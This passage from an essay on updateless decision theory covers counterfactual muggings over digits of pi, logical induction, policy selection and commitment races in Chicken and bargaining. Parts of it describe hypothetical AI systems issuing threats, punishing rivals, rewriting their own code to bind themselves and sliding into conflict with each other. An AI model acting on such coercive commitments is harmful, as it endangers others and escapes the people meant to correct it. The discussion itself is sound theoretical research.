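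Asking the agents for their probabilities doesn't help if their answers affect what they receive. Suppose each agent states a probability and, as in Dai's urn, its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Suppose also that each agent values its score on each side as it values money there. The second agent then does best by stating 1/2 for heads, although it believes the probability is 10/11.

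The standard theorems avoid this by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. When preferences may also be incomplete, *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that a set of expected utilities represents them. The value of a prize may depend on the state of the world in these expected utilities, but at least one of them must separate into a probability and an ordinary utility function.

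A "fixed prior" may express how much the agent cares about each possible world. Dai says updateless decision theory treats rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences of this kind, but he asks whether that is right and where such preferences would come from.

On this reading, an updateless agent that pays Omega may be certain that the coin landed heads and still care about what happens on tails. The agent that refuses Omega for the sake of the lizards also makes no mistake about which planet it is on. Pointing to the evidence won't change either agent's decision. But a measure of concern doesn't describe reality, so a defender of updatelessness can no longer argue that an agent must keep its prior because it is the most accurate description the agent has.

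The updateful agent wants money in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be. "Actual" is indexical here, like "now" for the discounter and "me" for the copies. Before the toss, either outcome could be actual, and afterwards only one is. The agent's reversal in the mugging is then another case of an indexical value that the agent would want to change if it thought ahead. Updateless theory excludes such values from its utility function from the start, so it can't show that caring only about the actual world is a mistake.

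## What happens when the uncertainty is about logic and mathematics

If an agent's prior expresses how much it cares about each possible world, what should it do about worlds that were never possible? This question arises when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent then faces logical uncertainty: it is uncertain about facts that it has not yet worked out but that follow from what it already knows.

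### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Omega picks a distant digit of pi that the agent has never calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even, and gives the agent $1,000 if so. The agent has no reason to think even is more likely than odd, so a policy of paying seems to be worth $450, just as it was with the coin. Then the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even, and Omega asks for the $100.

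If Omega deliberately picked an even digit, no agent could collect the reward. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, suggests that Omega could rule out this kind of cheating by asking the agent for a random number before describing the game.

Unlike the result of a coin flip, the parity of a digit of pi could not have been different, so the branch with the $1,000 contradicts arithmetic. The agent can also work out which branch is real by thinking, without any new information from outside.

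An early online discussion shows how hard people find a similar case. A digit of pi determines which of two AI systems controls the universe, one that wants paperclips or one that wants staples. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own product, or hand control to the loser, which will make 10²⁰ of its own. Before either has calculated the digit, a shared policy of handing over control is worth ½ × 10²⁰ to each, compared with ½ × 10¹⁰ for keeping it.

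One participant thought the winner should keep everything, because both systems can calculate the digit and use it when they work out a joint policy, which leaves the loser with nothing to offer. Another participant asked what the winner would have done if someone had offered to turn it into a system that hands over control before it had enough computing power to find the digit. It seems the winner should have accepted. The first participant changed position more than once and eventually admitted to being confused.

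Someone else in the discussion argued for paying Omega because about half of all such digits are odd and half are even, so an agent that always pays will do well overall. The reply, which I think is right, was that this answers a different question, about a whole class of muggings instead of one. Over many digits, a paying agent collects money on the odd ones, as it would if Omega kept tossing new coins, but that is no reason to pay when Omega will only ever use one digit.

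### Beliefs that change as the agent calculates

An updateless agent can evaluate a coin flip from its prior, but it is hard to say what its prior is for a digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An omniscient agent's prior assigns probability 1 to the true parity of every digit. If the digit is even and Omega asks for payment, this agent values paying at −$100 and refuses, even if it is updateless.

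To describe an agent that doesn't know the digit, we need an account of what beliefs about mathematics are reasonable for someone with limited computing power. The best-known account is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016. A logical inductor has a sequence of belief states, P₁, P₂, P₃, …, each assigning probabilities to finitely many sentences. We can think of these probabilities as prices. If "this digit is even" has a probability of 0.4, then a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true costs 40 cents.

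By the traditional test, such prices are acceptable only if no bookmaker could combine bets into a guaranteed profit. That test is too strict here, because a bookmaker who has calculated further than the agent can always win. Logical induction requires only that no trader using an efficient method can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss. Suppose the price of "even" stays at 50 cents for digit after digit, although a fast program could already have calculated each one. A trader running that program would buy only winning tickets and double its stake every time, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents.

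Beliefs that meet this condition eventually settle down, and the probability of any provable sentence approaches 1. But the condition says little about any particular stage. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think. The agent's beliefs about one digit might develop like this:

| Stage | Probability of "even" | Value of a policy of paying | Best policy |
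|---|---|---|---|
| It knows almost nothing about pi | 0.95 | −$45 | Refuse |
| It has learned that the digits look random | 0.5 | $450 | Pay |
| It has calculated the digit | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |

Telling this agent to follow its prior doesn't settle which row it should use. The top row comes first, but its 0.95 is an accident of how the inductor started. The middle row gives the answer expected by people who would pay in the coin case, but only because the agent stops there. Soto describes the choice of what to update on as a free parameter, since nothing in the theory fixes it.

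The agent can't remove the free parameter by first working out which stage would be best, because evaluating stages and policies is itself calculation, which changes the agent's beliefs as it proceeds. The amount of calculation is also a problem. With two actions and 100 possible observations, an updateless agent must compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or more than 10³⁰. As *Embedded Agency* points out, this leaves the hardest calculation to the agent's smaller, earlier self.

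It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and his co-authors replace the observation with the full list of the agent's current beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible belief state. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability so far. The inductor therefore has no probabilities for the belief states an updateless agent needs to average over.

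### What Omega would have to imagine

Omega also faces a difficulty, because when the digit is odd, it must predict what the agent would do if the digit were even. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with Demski, examines this prediction using a universal inductor, a logical inductor that starts without any mathematical theory and learns about one by conditioning on its theorems.

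In the essay's version, the agent sees the opening binary digits of pi, and Omega uses a much later digit to decide whether to give a $2 reward or ask for a $1 payment. With enough digits and computing time, the agent becomes nearly certain of the later digit. If that digit leads to the reward, a policy of paying is worth almost $2, because the agent is almost sure that Omega will never ask, so the agent adopts the policy and collects the reward. If the digit leads Omega to ask for payment, the same policy is worth almost −$1, and the agent refuses to pay.

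This seems too good to be true, and it depends on what Omega imagines. If Omega imagines only that the agent hears a false digit, the agent can tell that something is wrong, so it pays at no real cost and gets its $2. If Omega also imagines the agent's own calculations coming out differently, the imagined agent will believe the request is real and refuse.

The essay argues that Omega cannot change the calculations in isolation. A universal inductor's beliefs reflect the trades of every efficient method. Some traders calculate pi by familiar formulas, some by formulas nobody has invented yet, some by random sampling, and some inside encrypted programs. To make them all produce a false digit, Omega would have to falsify the mathematics they rely on, then whatever is connected to that, and eventually all of mathematics.

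Omega could change only the calculations it recognises, but then its prediction depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose the true digit is the one that brings the reward. An agent that calculates pi in an obscure way keeps its true belief inside Omega's imagined case, pays there, and gets the $2. An agent that uses a standard formula comes to believe the false digit, refuses, and gets nothing. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards a style of thinking instead of behaviour. The tiling theorems assume that problems are fair in roughly this sense, so they would not support paying here.

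This objection is weaker if Omega makes its prediction before calculating the digit. Omega then doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd, so it can forecast what the agent will do if asked without having to imagine false mathematics.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also identifies information that an agent can safely use. Suppose Omega will base a counterfactual mugging on one bit, and the agent can first look at a second bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the first matches it 75 per cent of the time. If the first bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have handed over the $1 had the bit been 0.

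- Paying whatever the clue is has an expected value of ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.
- Paying only if the clue is 1 has an expected value of ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

So the agent should look at the clue, as long as Omega keeps it the same when imagining the other value of the final bit. More generally, the agent should update on everything Omega holds fixed and then choose a policy for the rest, as it should with the practice tosses of a biased coin. If Omega changes one digit of pi and leaves matrix algebra alone, the agent loses nothing by learning matrix algebra. The essay's proof covers ordinary probabilities and does not quite extend to logical inductors. The essay's lesson is that an agent who pays may only be trying to control Omega's calculation, without caring about impossible worlds.

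### Knowing a fact without acting on it

The digit may be useful for something other than the mugging. In an example of Soto's, the host of a television quiz asks the agent for the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. If this is the only time the agent will need the digit, it can plan to calculate the digit, answer the host, and then forget it. If Omega's offer is the only mugging the agent will face, it can learn the digit and commit to paying in that one case. Either way, it wins the quiz and keeps its policy of paying.

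But an agent seldom knows which situations it will meet or how a given fact will bear on them, so it faces a trade-off. If it lets its later actions depend on the digit, it will do better wherever the digit is useful but lose the benefits of acting on the same policy in both branches. It faces the same choice for every other mathematical fact, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Soto worries that the agent must decide beforehand which actions may depend on which facts, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

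Soto gives a regress argument against the proposal that the agent should learn everything and then decide what to use. Suppose the agent has found that the digit is even and is considering whether to use this. If its way of deciding takes the digit into account, it will refuse, because it will see that refusing saves $100. If its way of deciding ignores the digit, the agent is already being updateless about it. Adding a further procedure to choose between these two ways of deciding raises the same question about that procedure.

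The regress applies to one fact at a time, so an agent can still be partly updateless. Whether it uses the digit can depend on other things it has learned, such as how reliable Omega is. Soto counts infinitely many partly updateless theories between the two extremes. He adds that they don't form a single scale, since each of two theories may update on a fact that the other ignores. The regress does rule out a neutral procedure for examining all the facts and choosing which to ignore.

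In another discussion, a participant denied that updating and not updating compete. An agent can know the digit the whole time, choose its policy without using that knowledge, and then immediately apply the policy to what it knows. This is how an updateless agent treats a coin flip. This is harder with mathematics, because the agent has to recognise which of its other beliefs depend on the digit before it can set the digit aside. If mathematical beliefs are as entangled as *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests, the agent may be unable to do this.

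In a 2023 technical report, Soto and Demski tried to build a logically updateless agent using logical inductors. They wanted a tiling result, and they had to add further conditions on the agent's beliefs just to define a version of updateless decision theory. Soto says that the resulting framework only made the trade-off look more fundamental. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later wrote that the resulting version of the theory was not very good and that the work produced no tiling theorem. Soto grants that a failed attempt is only slight evidence that nobody can succeed. He puts more weight on the regress, which doesn't depend on the details of logical induction.

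### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post found logical updatelessness too messy and preferred to give it up. They proposed that an agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. This agent pays when Omega uses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the problems involving predictors that the commenter expects to be common in real life.

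An agent that follows the proposal lacks self-endorsement. Before calculating the digit, it considers a policy of paying to be worth $450, but it knows that it will refuse to pay once it has finished the calculation, so it would like to bind itself. The commenter accepts this loss and says that the agent can use any available commitment device, such as building another agent that will pay. Soto answers that the agent would have to commit before it had thought about much, so the commitment might be a bad one.

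Soto also doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can't cleanly separate truths that hold because of what words mean from truths that hold because of how the world is. The commenter did not see the problem, since one can give an agent a prior over universes and a channel for its observations, and let it update on whatever it works out internally. Another commenter drew the line at what an agent could work out with unlimited computing power. It could work out every digit of pi, but not which of many possible universes it was in.

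These definitions seem clear enough to build an agent with, but the line they draw between observation and calculation can be strange. If the agent reads on a calculator that the digit is even, it has made an observation and should pay Omega, but if it does the same calculation in its head, it should refuse. Predicting a coin toss may also be partly calculation, since someone who knew exactly how the coin left the thumb might be able to calculate how it would land. Soto is willing to set this objection aside and suppose that all sufficiently advanced agents would draw the line in the same place.

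Soto's other objection is that some agents may still try to gain by not updating on logic. If he were sure that everyone else had given this up, he would too. But agents may start with very different priors, and some may make commitments before their beliefs converge. Soto expects muggings over digits of pi to be rare, but he thinks bargaining might produce equivalent situations, because thinking about what an opponent will do is also a kind of calculation. The commenter asked why it would matter if a few agents behaved this way, and asked for a realistic bargaining problem in which not updating helps. Soto was short of time and did not give one in the thread. Until someone does, the strongest objection to the compromise is that the agent would want to bind itself, which the compromise's defender has already accepted.

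DiGiovanni objects to commitments that no earlier self could have made. This gives another reason to treat logic differently, because nobody was ever ignorant of all logic and able to choose a policy. The objection applies to an updateless agent that tries to reason from before it knew any mathematics, but not to every policy of paying on a digit of pi, since the agent didn't know the digit yesterday and could have bound itself then. One could reply that a logical inductor has a first stage, P₁, at which it knew almost nothing. But its beliefs at that stage are close to arbitrary, so it is hard to see why the agent should respect them now.

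### Letting a less informed self choose

Most constructive proposals assume that some earlier stage must choose the policy, and look for ways to let that stage use what the agent learns later. *Embedded Agency* treats trust in a later self as part of robust delegation, the general problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor. The earlier self knows too little to make each decision well, but the later self, which knows more, may no longer care about the branches the earlier self cared about.

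The earlier self must therefore trust its successor. An agent that trusts its later self without any reason may put off a task forever, because each day it is confident that it will do it later. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

Demski proposed an approach called policy selection, in which a small agent that has done little calculation chooses a policy, and a big agent with much more computing power carries it out. Suppose the small agent can calculate the first thousand digits of pi and the big agent the first million. If Omega uses digit 500, the small agent already knows it and tells the big agent to refuse to pay when Omega asks. If Omega uses digit 500,000, the small agent thinks even and odd are equally likely and recommends paying. The big agent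 then pays, even though it knows the digit.

Policy selection also helps an agent that reasons better than the predictor it faces. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has so little computing power that the agent can work out the prediction. An agent that does this before choosing will treat the closed box's contents as settled and take both boxes. Even a weak predictor can foresee that, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead uses a short calculation to settle on a policy of taking only the closed box before it works out the prediction, the predictor can follow that calculation and put the prize in.

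Soto favours a version in which the small agent also keeps learning, but much more slowly. If Omega comes back every week about digit 500,000, the payments will stop once the small agent has calculated that far, but they will never stop if Omega moves to a more distant digit each week and stays ahead of the small agent. Demski described the same pattern of slow learning for coins. Soto suspects that the trade-off makes any problem this approach can't solve unsolvable.

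Policy selection still has a free parameter, which is now the size of the small agent. A very small agent may recommend policies based on nonsense, while a large one will know the digits it was supposed not to know. For a digit of pi as easy to calculate as the tenth, there may be no stage at which the agent has sensible beliefs about pi but doesn't yet know the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* accepts that policy selection can handle sufficiently hard facts, but not that it does so in a principled way.

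*a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent with one part that learns logical facts and another that chooses a policy. The paper concludes that this design fails because it doesn't distinguish being updateless about which logical theory is true from being updateless about calculations. For example, an agent can be quite uncertain which axioms to accept and still have no doubt about a given digit of pi, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough to calculate that digit will give the same answer.

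Diffractor's work on UDT 1.01 is more optimistic. According to Soto's summary, the results show that updateless policies are not so hard to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume, however, that there isn't too much information that would hurt the agent to learn. Soto compares such "information traps" to the deadly traps that theories of trial-and-error learning have to exclude. The assumption may be reasonable, since most mathematics has nothing to do with any predictor. But it limits the number of cases like the mugging over a digit of pi, so the results can't show that an agent would cope in a world full of such cases.

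Other researchers are trying to extend the tiling theorems to agents with limited computing power. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for decisions based on logical induction, and hopes to improve on it using the work with Soto. Eisenstat has also modified logical induction so that one can read each change in the agent's beliefs as ordinary conditioning on an observation. This gives the agent probabilities for the very long sentences that describe its later beliefs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture, but have not proved, that with some further conditions an updateless agent that scores one action at a time could use these beliefs. One condition, which Soto proposed, is that an agent confident that something holds for every number should be equally confident that it holds for any particular number, however long the sentence is. Another is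 that the expected value of the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expected values.

A later, unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the assumption in the earlier proof that comes closest to omniscience, namely that the agent already knows how good its later choice will be. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, then rewriting itself can seem better than its best ordinary action by at most ε. The manuscript argues that if the agent faces the same choices repeatedly, its average error shrinks towards zero. This result requires either extra assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or an agent that keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. An agent can learn from such experiments how its policy pays off over many digits of pi, but not what it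 would have received if one particular digit had been different.

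## Commitment races between updateless agents

Omega predicts what an agent will do and pays out by a fixed rule. It wants nothing from the agent, and the agent can't persuade it to use a different rule. When two updateless agents meet, each has to predict the other, and each would prefer that the other adapt.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that swerving costs a driver 1 in lost pride whatever the other driver does. The payoffs to one driver are then:

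| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

Alice decides to watch Bob and choose the best reply. If he swerves she will dare, and if he dares she will swerve, so she will never crash. But if Bob knows this, he will dare, because he gets 0 by daring and −1 by swerving. Alice then gets −1. If she had thrown her steering wheel out of the window where Bob could see it, he would have swerved, because he would have gotten −10 by daring and −1 by swerving.

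Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both drivers see this. He focuses on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, which is close to consequentialism in dynamic choice. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to threats they believe. Each therefore gains by committing first. The same pressure arises when two agents divide a pie, or when one can seriously hurt the other.

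Bob commits "before" Alice if she has learned of his commitment by the time she makes her own choice, even if she chooses earlier in time. For example, if Alice decides in January after correctly predicting what Bob will commit to in June, Bob has moved first.

### A bet on the other driver

Suppose an agent thinks that if it commits to daring, the other driver will yield with probability *q*. Committing has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *q*) and yielding has a payoff of −1, so the agent commits if *q* is above 0.9. If two such agents meet, each with *q* = 0.95, each expects −0.5 from committing, which is better than −1, so both commit, crash and get −10 each.

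Each agent followed the policy that was best under its prior, and neither would have wanted to rewrite itself beforehand. They lost because their priors did not match, since each gave a probability of only 5 per cent to meeting an opponent that would act as it did. Choosing one policy under one prior keeps an agent's own selves from working against each other, but it does not coordinate the agent with others.

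An agent could avoid the worst of this by adding an exception to its policy, such as "dare, unless the other driver has already thrown away the wheel". But an opponent that foresees the exception will throw away the wheel, and the agent will get −1. An agent with *q* = 0.95 expects the exception to lose more utility than it saves. If it is updateless, it will then drive on even when it can see that the other car has no steering wheel, for the same reason that it takes the box with the bomb in MacAskill's example.

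Accurate beliefs would limit such bets. If a share *x* of drivers dare no matter what and the rest give way, daring is worth −10*x*, so it beats swerving only when *x* is below one in ten. Drivers who learned from experience would stop committing once more than a tenth of the others had committed. The danger is greatest for agents that fix *q* before they have any experience of this kind.

Agents can get into this trouble without being greedy. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution (which Geometric UDT also uses), while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

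Two reasonable standards can clash. Suppose the agents must divide 100 acres, and the first can use all of the land but the second can use only 50 acres. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first gets 66⅔ acres and the second 33⅓. If each has adopted the standard that happens to favour it, their demands total 116⅔ acres, and each regards the other as the aggressor.

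Kokotajlo argues that agents may not yet be clever in the ways needed to foresee this and commit to something more sensible, because the race pushes them to commit sooner than they should. All would do better if everyone first learned more, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Kokotajlo also considers why threats of this kind are fairly rare among people, who can seldom bind themselves completely. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how that would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked. An AI system might bind itself by altering its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He says he isn't certain the problem is big, but that the stakes justify much more thought than it has had. When he first learned about updatelessness,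 he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself.

### Deciding while ignorant

Once an updateless agent has settled on a policy of daring, it can study its opponent as closely as it likes, because nothing it learns will change what it does. The difficulty comes earlier, while the agent is still choosing a policy.

Soto points out that an agent can learn about its opponent's move without seeing it. Thinking about what the opponent might do, or even about the basic incentives of the game, can count as updating. An agent with only a vague opinion about its opponent may therefore worry that if it thinks further, it will learn that the opponent is going to dare. It would then want to swerve, and an opponent that predicted this would dare for that reason. So the agent commits at once, based on its vague opinion.

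This makes the quality of the opinion very important. An agent whose first guess is *q* = 0.95 might, after a minute's thought, notice that its opponent is reasoning in the same way and lower *q* to 0.3. But by the first guess, committing now is worth −0.5, while thinking is worth −1 if the agent expects to give way afterward. The first guess therefore favors committing without the thinking that would have corrected it.

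In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski describes two interacting updateless agents. Each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, so that it can choose the best policy for dealing with the other. Each must do this without using what it learns, and he calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing an action, but an agent that wants others to take its policy into account must choose early, and in a way simple enough for them to predict.

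An updateless agent has an advantage over an updateful opponent because the opponent adapts to it. Two updateless agents in effect choose simultaneously, as if each had to write down its decision without seeing the other's. Demski notes that ordinary agents also have to move simultaneously in many games, but that they can use experience to guess what the others will do.

Chicken has two outcomes in which each driver's move is the best reply to the other's, and the drivers need some way to settle on the same one. In most accounts of how players do this, they play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. But the folk theorem shows that a repeated game can have a great many stable outcomes, some very bad for everyone. Demski still concludes that, to coordinate, agents need some form of learning, at least about the results of their own reasoning.

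Demski extends the point to moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know who they were. If everyone has the same prior, they can all step behind the same veil. In practice, people's expectations are similar because they have long lived in the same world and learned a lot about it. If they set aside what they have learned, they have no reason to expect their remaining beliefs to match. Demski suggests that agents might do better with a veil carefully constructed from what they have learned, but he leaves unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

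The commenter who proposed updating on calculations but not on observations thinks that commitment races would then "bottom out in a reasonable way". Such an agent can calculate that its opponent will dare, and then swerve. This prevents a crash, but it puts the agent in Alice's position whenever its opponent ignores such calculations.

### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a commitment. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. If the other player demands $6 when he considers $5 fair, he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they commit.

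The same method works in Chicken. Let the fair outcome be a coin toss that decides who swerves, worth −0.5 to each driver. If the other driver refuses the toss and commits to daring, the agent can dare with a probability slightly above 5 per cent. Daring is then worth slightly less than −10 × 0.05 = −0.5 to the other driver, who would have done better to accept the toss. The agent also loses by carrying out this policy, since it gets about −1.45 instead of the −1 it would get by swerving.

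This deterrent loses much less when it fails than a promise always to drive on. Suppose a share *m* of opponents will dare whatever the agent's policy is, while the rest predict the policy and accept the coin toss if daring would not benefit them. Always giving way is worth −1. Always daring back is worth −10*m* − 0.5(1 − *m*), which is better than −1 only if *m* is below 1/19, or about 5 per cent. Daring back 5 per cent of the time is worth about −1.45*m* − 0.5(1 − *m*), which is better than −1 if *m* is below about 53 per cent. So an agent that uses Yudkowsky's method can be quite wrong about its opponents and still do better than if it always gave way.

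The method also limits the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. In the dispute over 100 acres, the second agent thinks the first deserves 50 acres, but the first demands 66⅔. The second agent should agree with a probability just below 50/66⅔, or three quarters. The chance of conflict is then about 25% instead of 100%.

But the first agent could see this refusal as bullying and punish it, to teach others to accept its standard. DiGiovanni makes a more general version of this point about threats. A target has a reason to refuse threats whatever the threatener does, since that will discourage threats, but the threatener likewise has a reason to carry them out whatever the target does, since that will discourage refusal. The argument for standing firm works equally well for both sides, so it can't show which will give way.

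Some comments on Demski's essay discuss an agent that faces this decision after its opponent has already committed. One commenter distinguished a madman, who would have dared whatever the agent's policy, from a "formerly smart madman", who made himself mad because he expected the agent to swerve. The agent should swerve for the first and crash into the second. If it has that policy, no smart opponent will want to go mad, so the crash will almost never happen.

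Another participant replied that this requires an agent to work out that its opponent will not swerve and then not treat that as settled, which nobody knows how to do in general. The commenter had proposed a formal version of an updateless agent that chooses by what it can prove about its own actions. The participant asked what a human should do in a game of Chicken against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decisions. The human should drive on, because the agent will foresee this and swerve. The commenter agreed that he would drive on too. The agent with far more computing power therefore loses, because it can predict what the human will do.

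Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in 1984. Two people share an island, and one, who always carries out his threats, uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, but the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one, and a time-slice theorist would agree. An updateless agent treats becoming such a person and refusing the threat as a single decision.

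A commitment also influences the other player only if that player learns of it. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't see whether the other has thrown away the steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw it away. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment to act on one's prior. The blindfold protects a driver from pressure, but whether she crashes still depends on how well she guesses what the other driver will do.

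*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes that each agent deliberately make its commitment before it simulates the other closely enough to read the other's commitment. The essay argues that agents have enough time, because each can think for as long as it likes before running that simulation. Each agent then commits to a share of the pie and to a graduated punishment if the shares overlap.

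In the author's example, both agents demand 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If each ends up with a share *s*, then

*s* = 49 − ½ × (51 − *s*),

so *s* = 47. A small overlap therefore costs each agent only a few points. The additional punishment is there to make greed expensive. If an agent only ever lost what it held above 49 per cent, it could demand 70 in the hope of meeting someone who asked for 30, and lose nothing if it was wrong. With the punishment, the losses grow quickly. By the same rule, two agents that each demand 60 and tolerate 40 would end up with 20 each, and with demands of two thirds they would destroy the whole pie.

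The author became less confident within a week. On 13 April the author put the chance that the solution works at only 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent that refuses unfair demands could make an exception for opponents that committed themselves before they could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, since it spares the agent a fight and can't encourage opponents that knew nothing of it. But if agents add the exception, those who commit in ignorance of it win, and the race may start again. The author still thinks the scheme might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

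A commenter on the essay thought the exception was a mistake, because refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the opponent has since made itself unable to negotiate. If many agents hide behind such commitments, others will grow suspicious of all of them and refuse. The author came to think this might be a better account than the original, though it requires simple agents to be influenced by how more complex agents would respond to them.

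Soto doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. He accepts that a superintelligent system will do many things that seem impossible to us, such as beating any human at Go. But beating a copy of itself at Go does not become easier as it improves, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. Their ability to coordinate may grow faster, but Soto says this is a further assumption, and he has found no convincing argument for it.

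He considers several hopeful claims, including that most superintelligent systems will converge on one well-defined degree of updatelessness and that they will easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. His rough estimate for these is below 50 per cent. Doubting that coordination will be easy doesn't imply that catastrophic conflict is the most likely result.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni is more optimistic about the outcome. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he considers the usual arguments for this conclusion overconfident. Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle commitments well, but he worries that people will build systems that follow the textbook theories, which recommend the best reply to whatever the opponent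 has done.

Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution needs, and could not derive one from first principles. In games with an obvious fair outcome, Yudkowsky's view is better supported than the objections suggest, because his method tolerates a large share of stubborn opponents. His view is weaker where the players can reasonably disagree about what is fair, as they do over the 100 acres.

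### What could prevent a crash

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. Each driver could commit to a rule such as "if you have made a compatible commitment, we toss a coin and the loser swerves", which gives each an expected utility of −0.5. AI systems might do this by reading each other's source code, and DiGiovanni notes that they could cooperate this way without following any unusual decision theory.

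The rule also has to cover opponents whose commitments are not compatible. If the agent dares against them, two agents with slightly different rules will crash, but if it swerves, others have a reason to adopt incompatible commitments. Daring back 5 per cent of the time is a compromise, but the agent still needs a view about which coin toss, or which division of the land, is fair. Conditional commitments therefore depend on agents being able to verify one another's rules and having similar enough ideas of fairness. They also depend on the agent having listed the right exceptions when it wrote its rule, although it may later meet a kind of opponent it never considered.

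Kokotajlo suggests a more cautious first step, in which an agent studies bargaining in general and adopts a good strategy before thinking in detail about what particular opponents might do. This assumes the agent can tell safe topics from dangerous ones before it thinks about them. Soto agrees that some patterns of this kind may exist, but his worry about agents with different priors applies here too.

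Another proposal gives agents a fixed period, say a minute, to withdraw a commitment before it becomes binding. Agents publish their commitments on a shared register, which records their order of arrival. Only the agent that published later may make its final decision depend on what the earlier one decides.

Suppose Alice publishes "I dare" at one second past noon, and Bob, who hasn't yet seen this, publishes the same thing a second later. Before the minute is up, each submits a sealed final decision. Alice decides to stand by her commitment, and Bob decides to withdraw his if she stands by hers. When they open the decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets −1. The decisions are sealed so that Alice and Bob can't start a second race to announce that they will not withdraw. Anyone who learns a final decision early can cancel the commitment, so Alice and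 Bob each have a strong reason to keep their decisions secret.

There is still a race to publish first, but Bob loses 1 instead of 10 if Alice wins it, and both drivers have time to discover that their commitments clash and to look for a better deal. Bob might offer Alice a payment of 0.25 and a public statement that she won, provided they both stop. If the statement means that Alice loses no pride and Bob loses only half of his, they end up with 0.25 and −0.75, which is better for both than 0 and −1. An additional rule lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on Bob going through with this offer.

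The scheme needs a register that everyone trusts, and commitments outside the register must be harder to make or less credible. Its designer considers this the most difficult part, because an agent that could bind itself more quickly outside it would do so. Bob could also ignore the order and stand firm to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The scheme can't help agents that never communicate and only predict each other, since they have no register to publish on.

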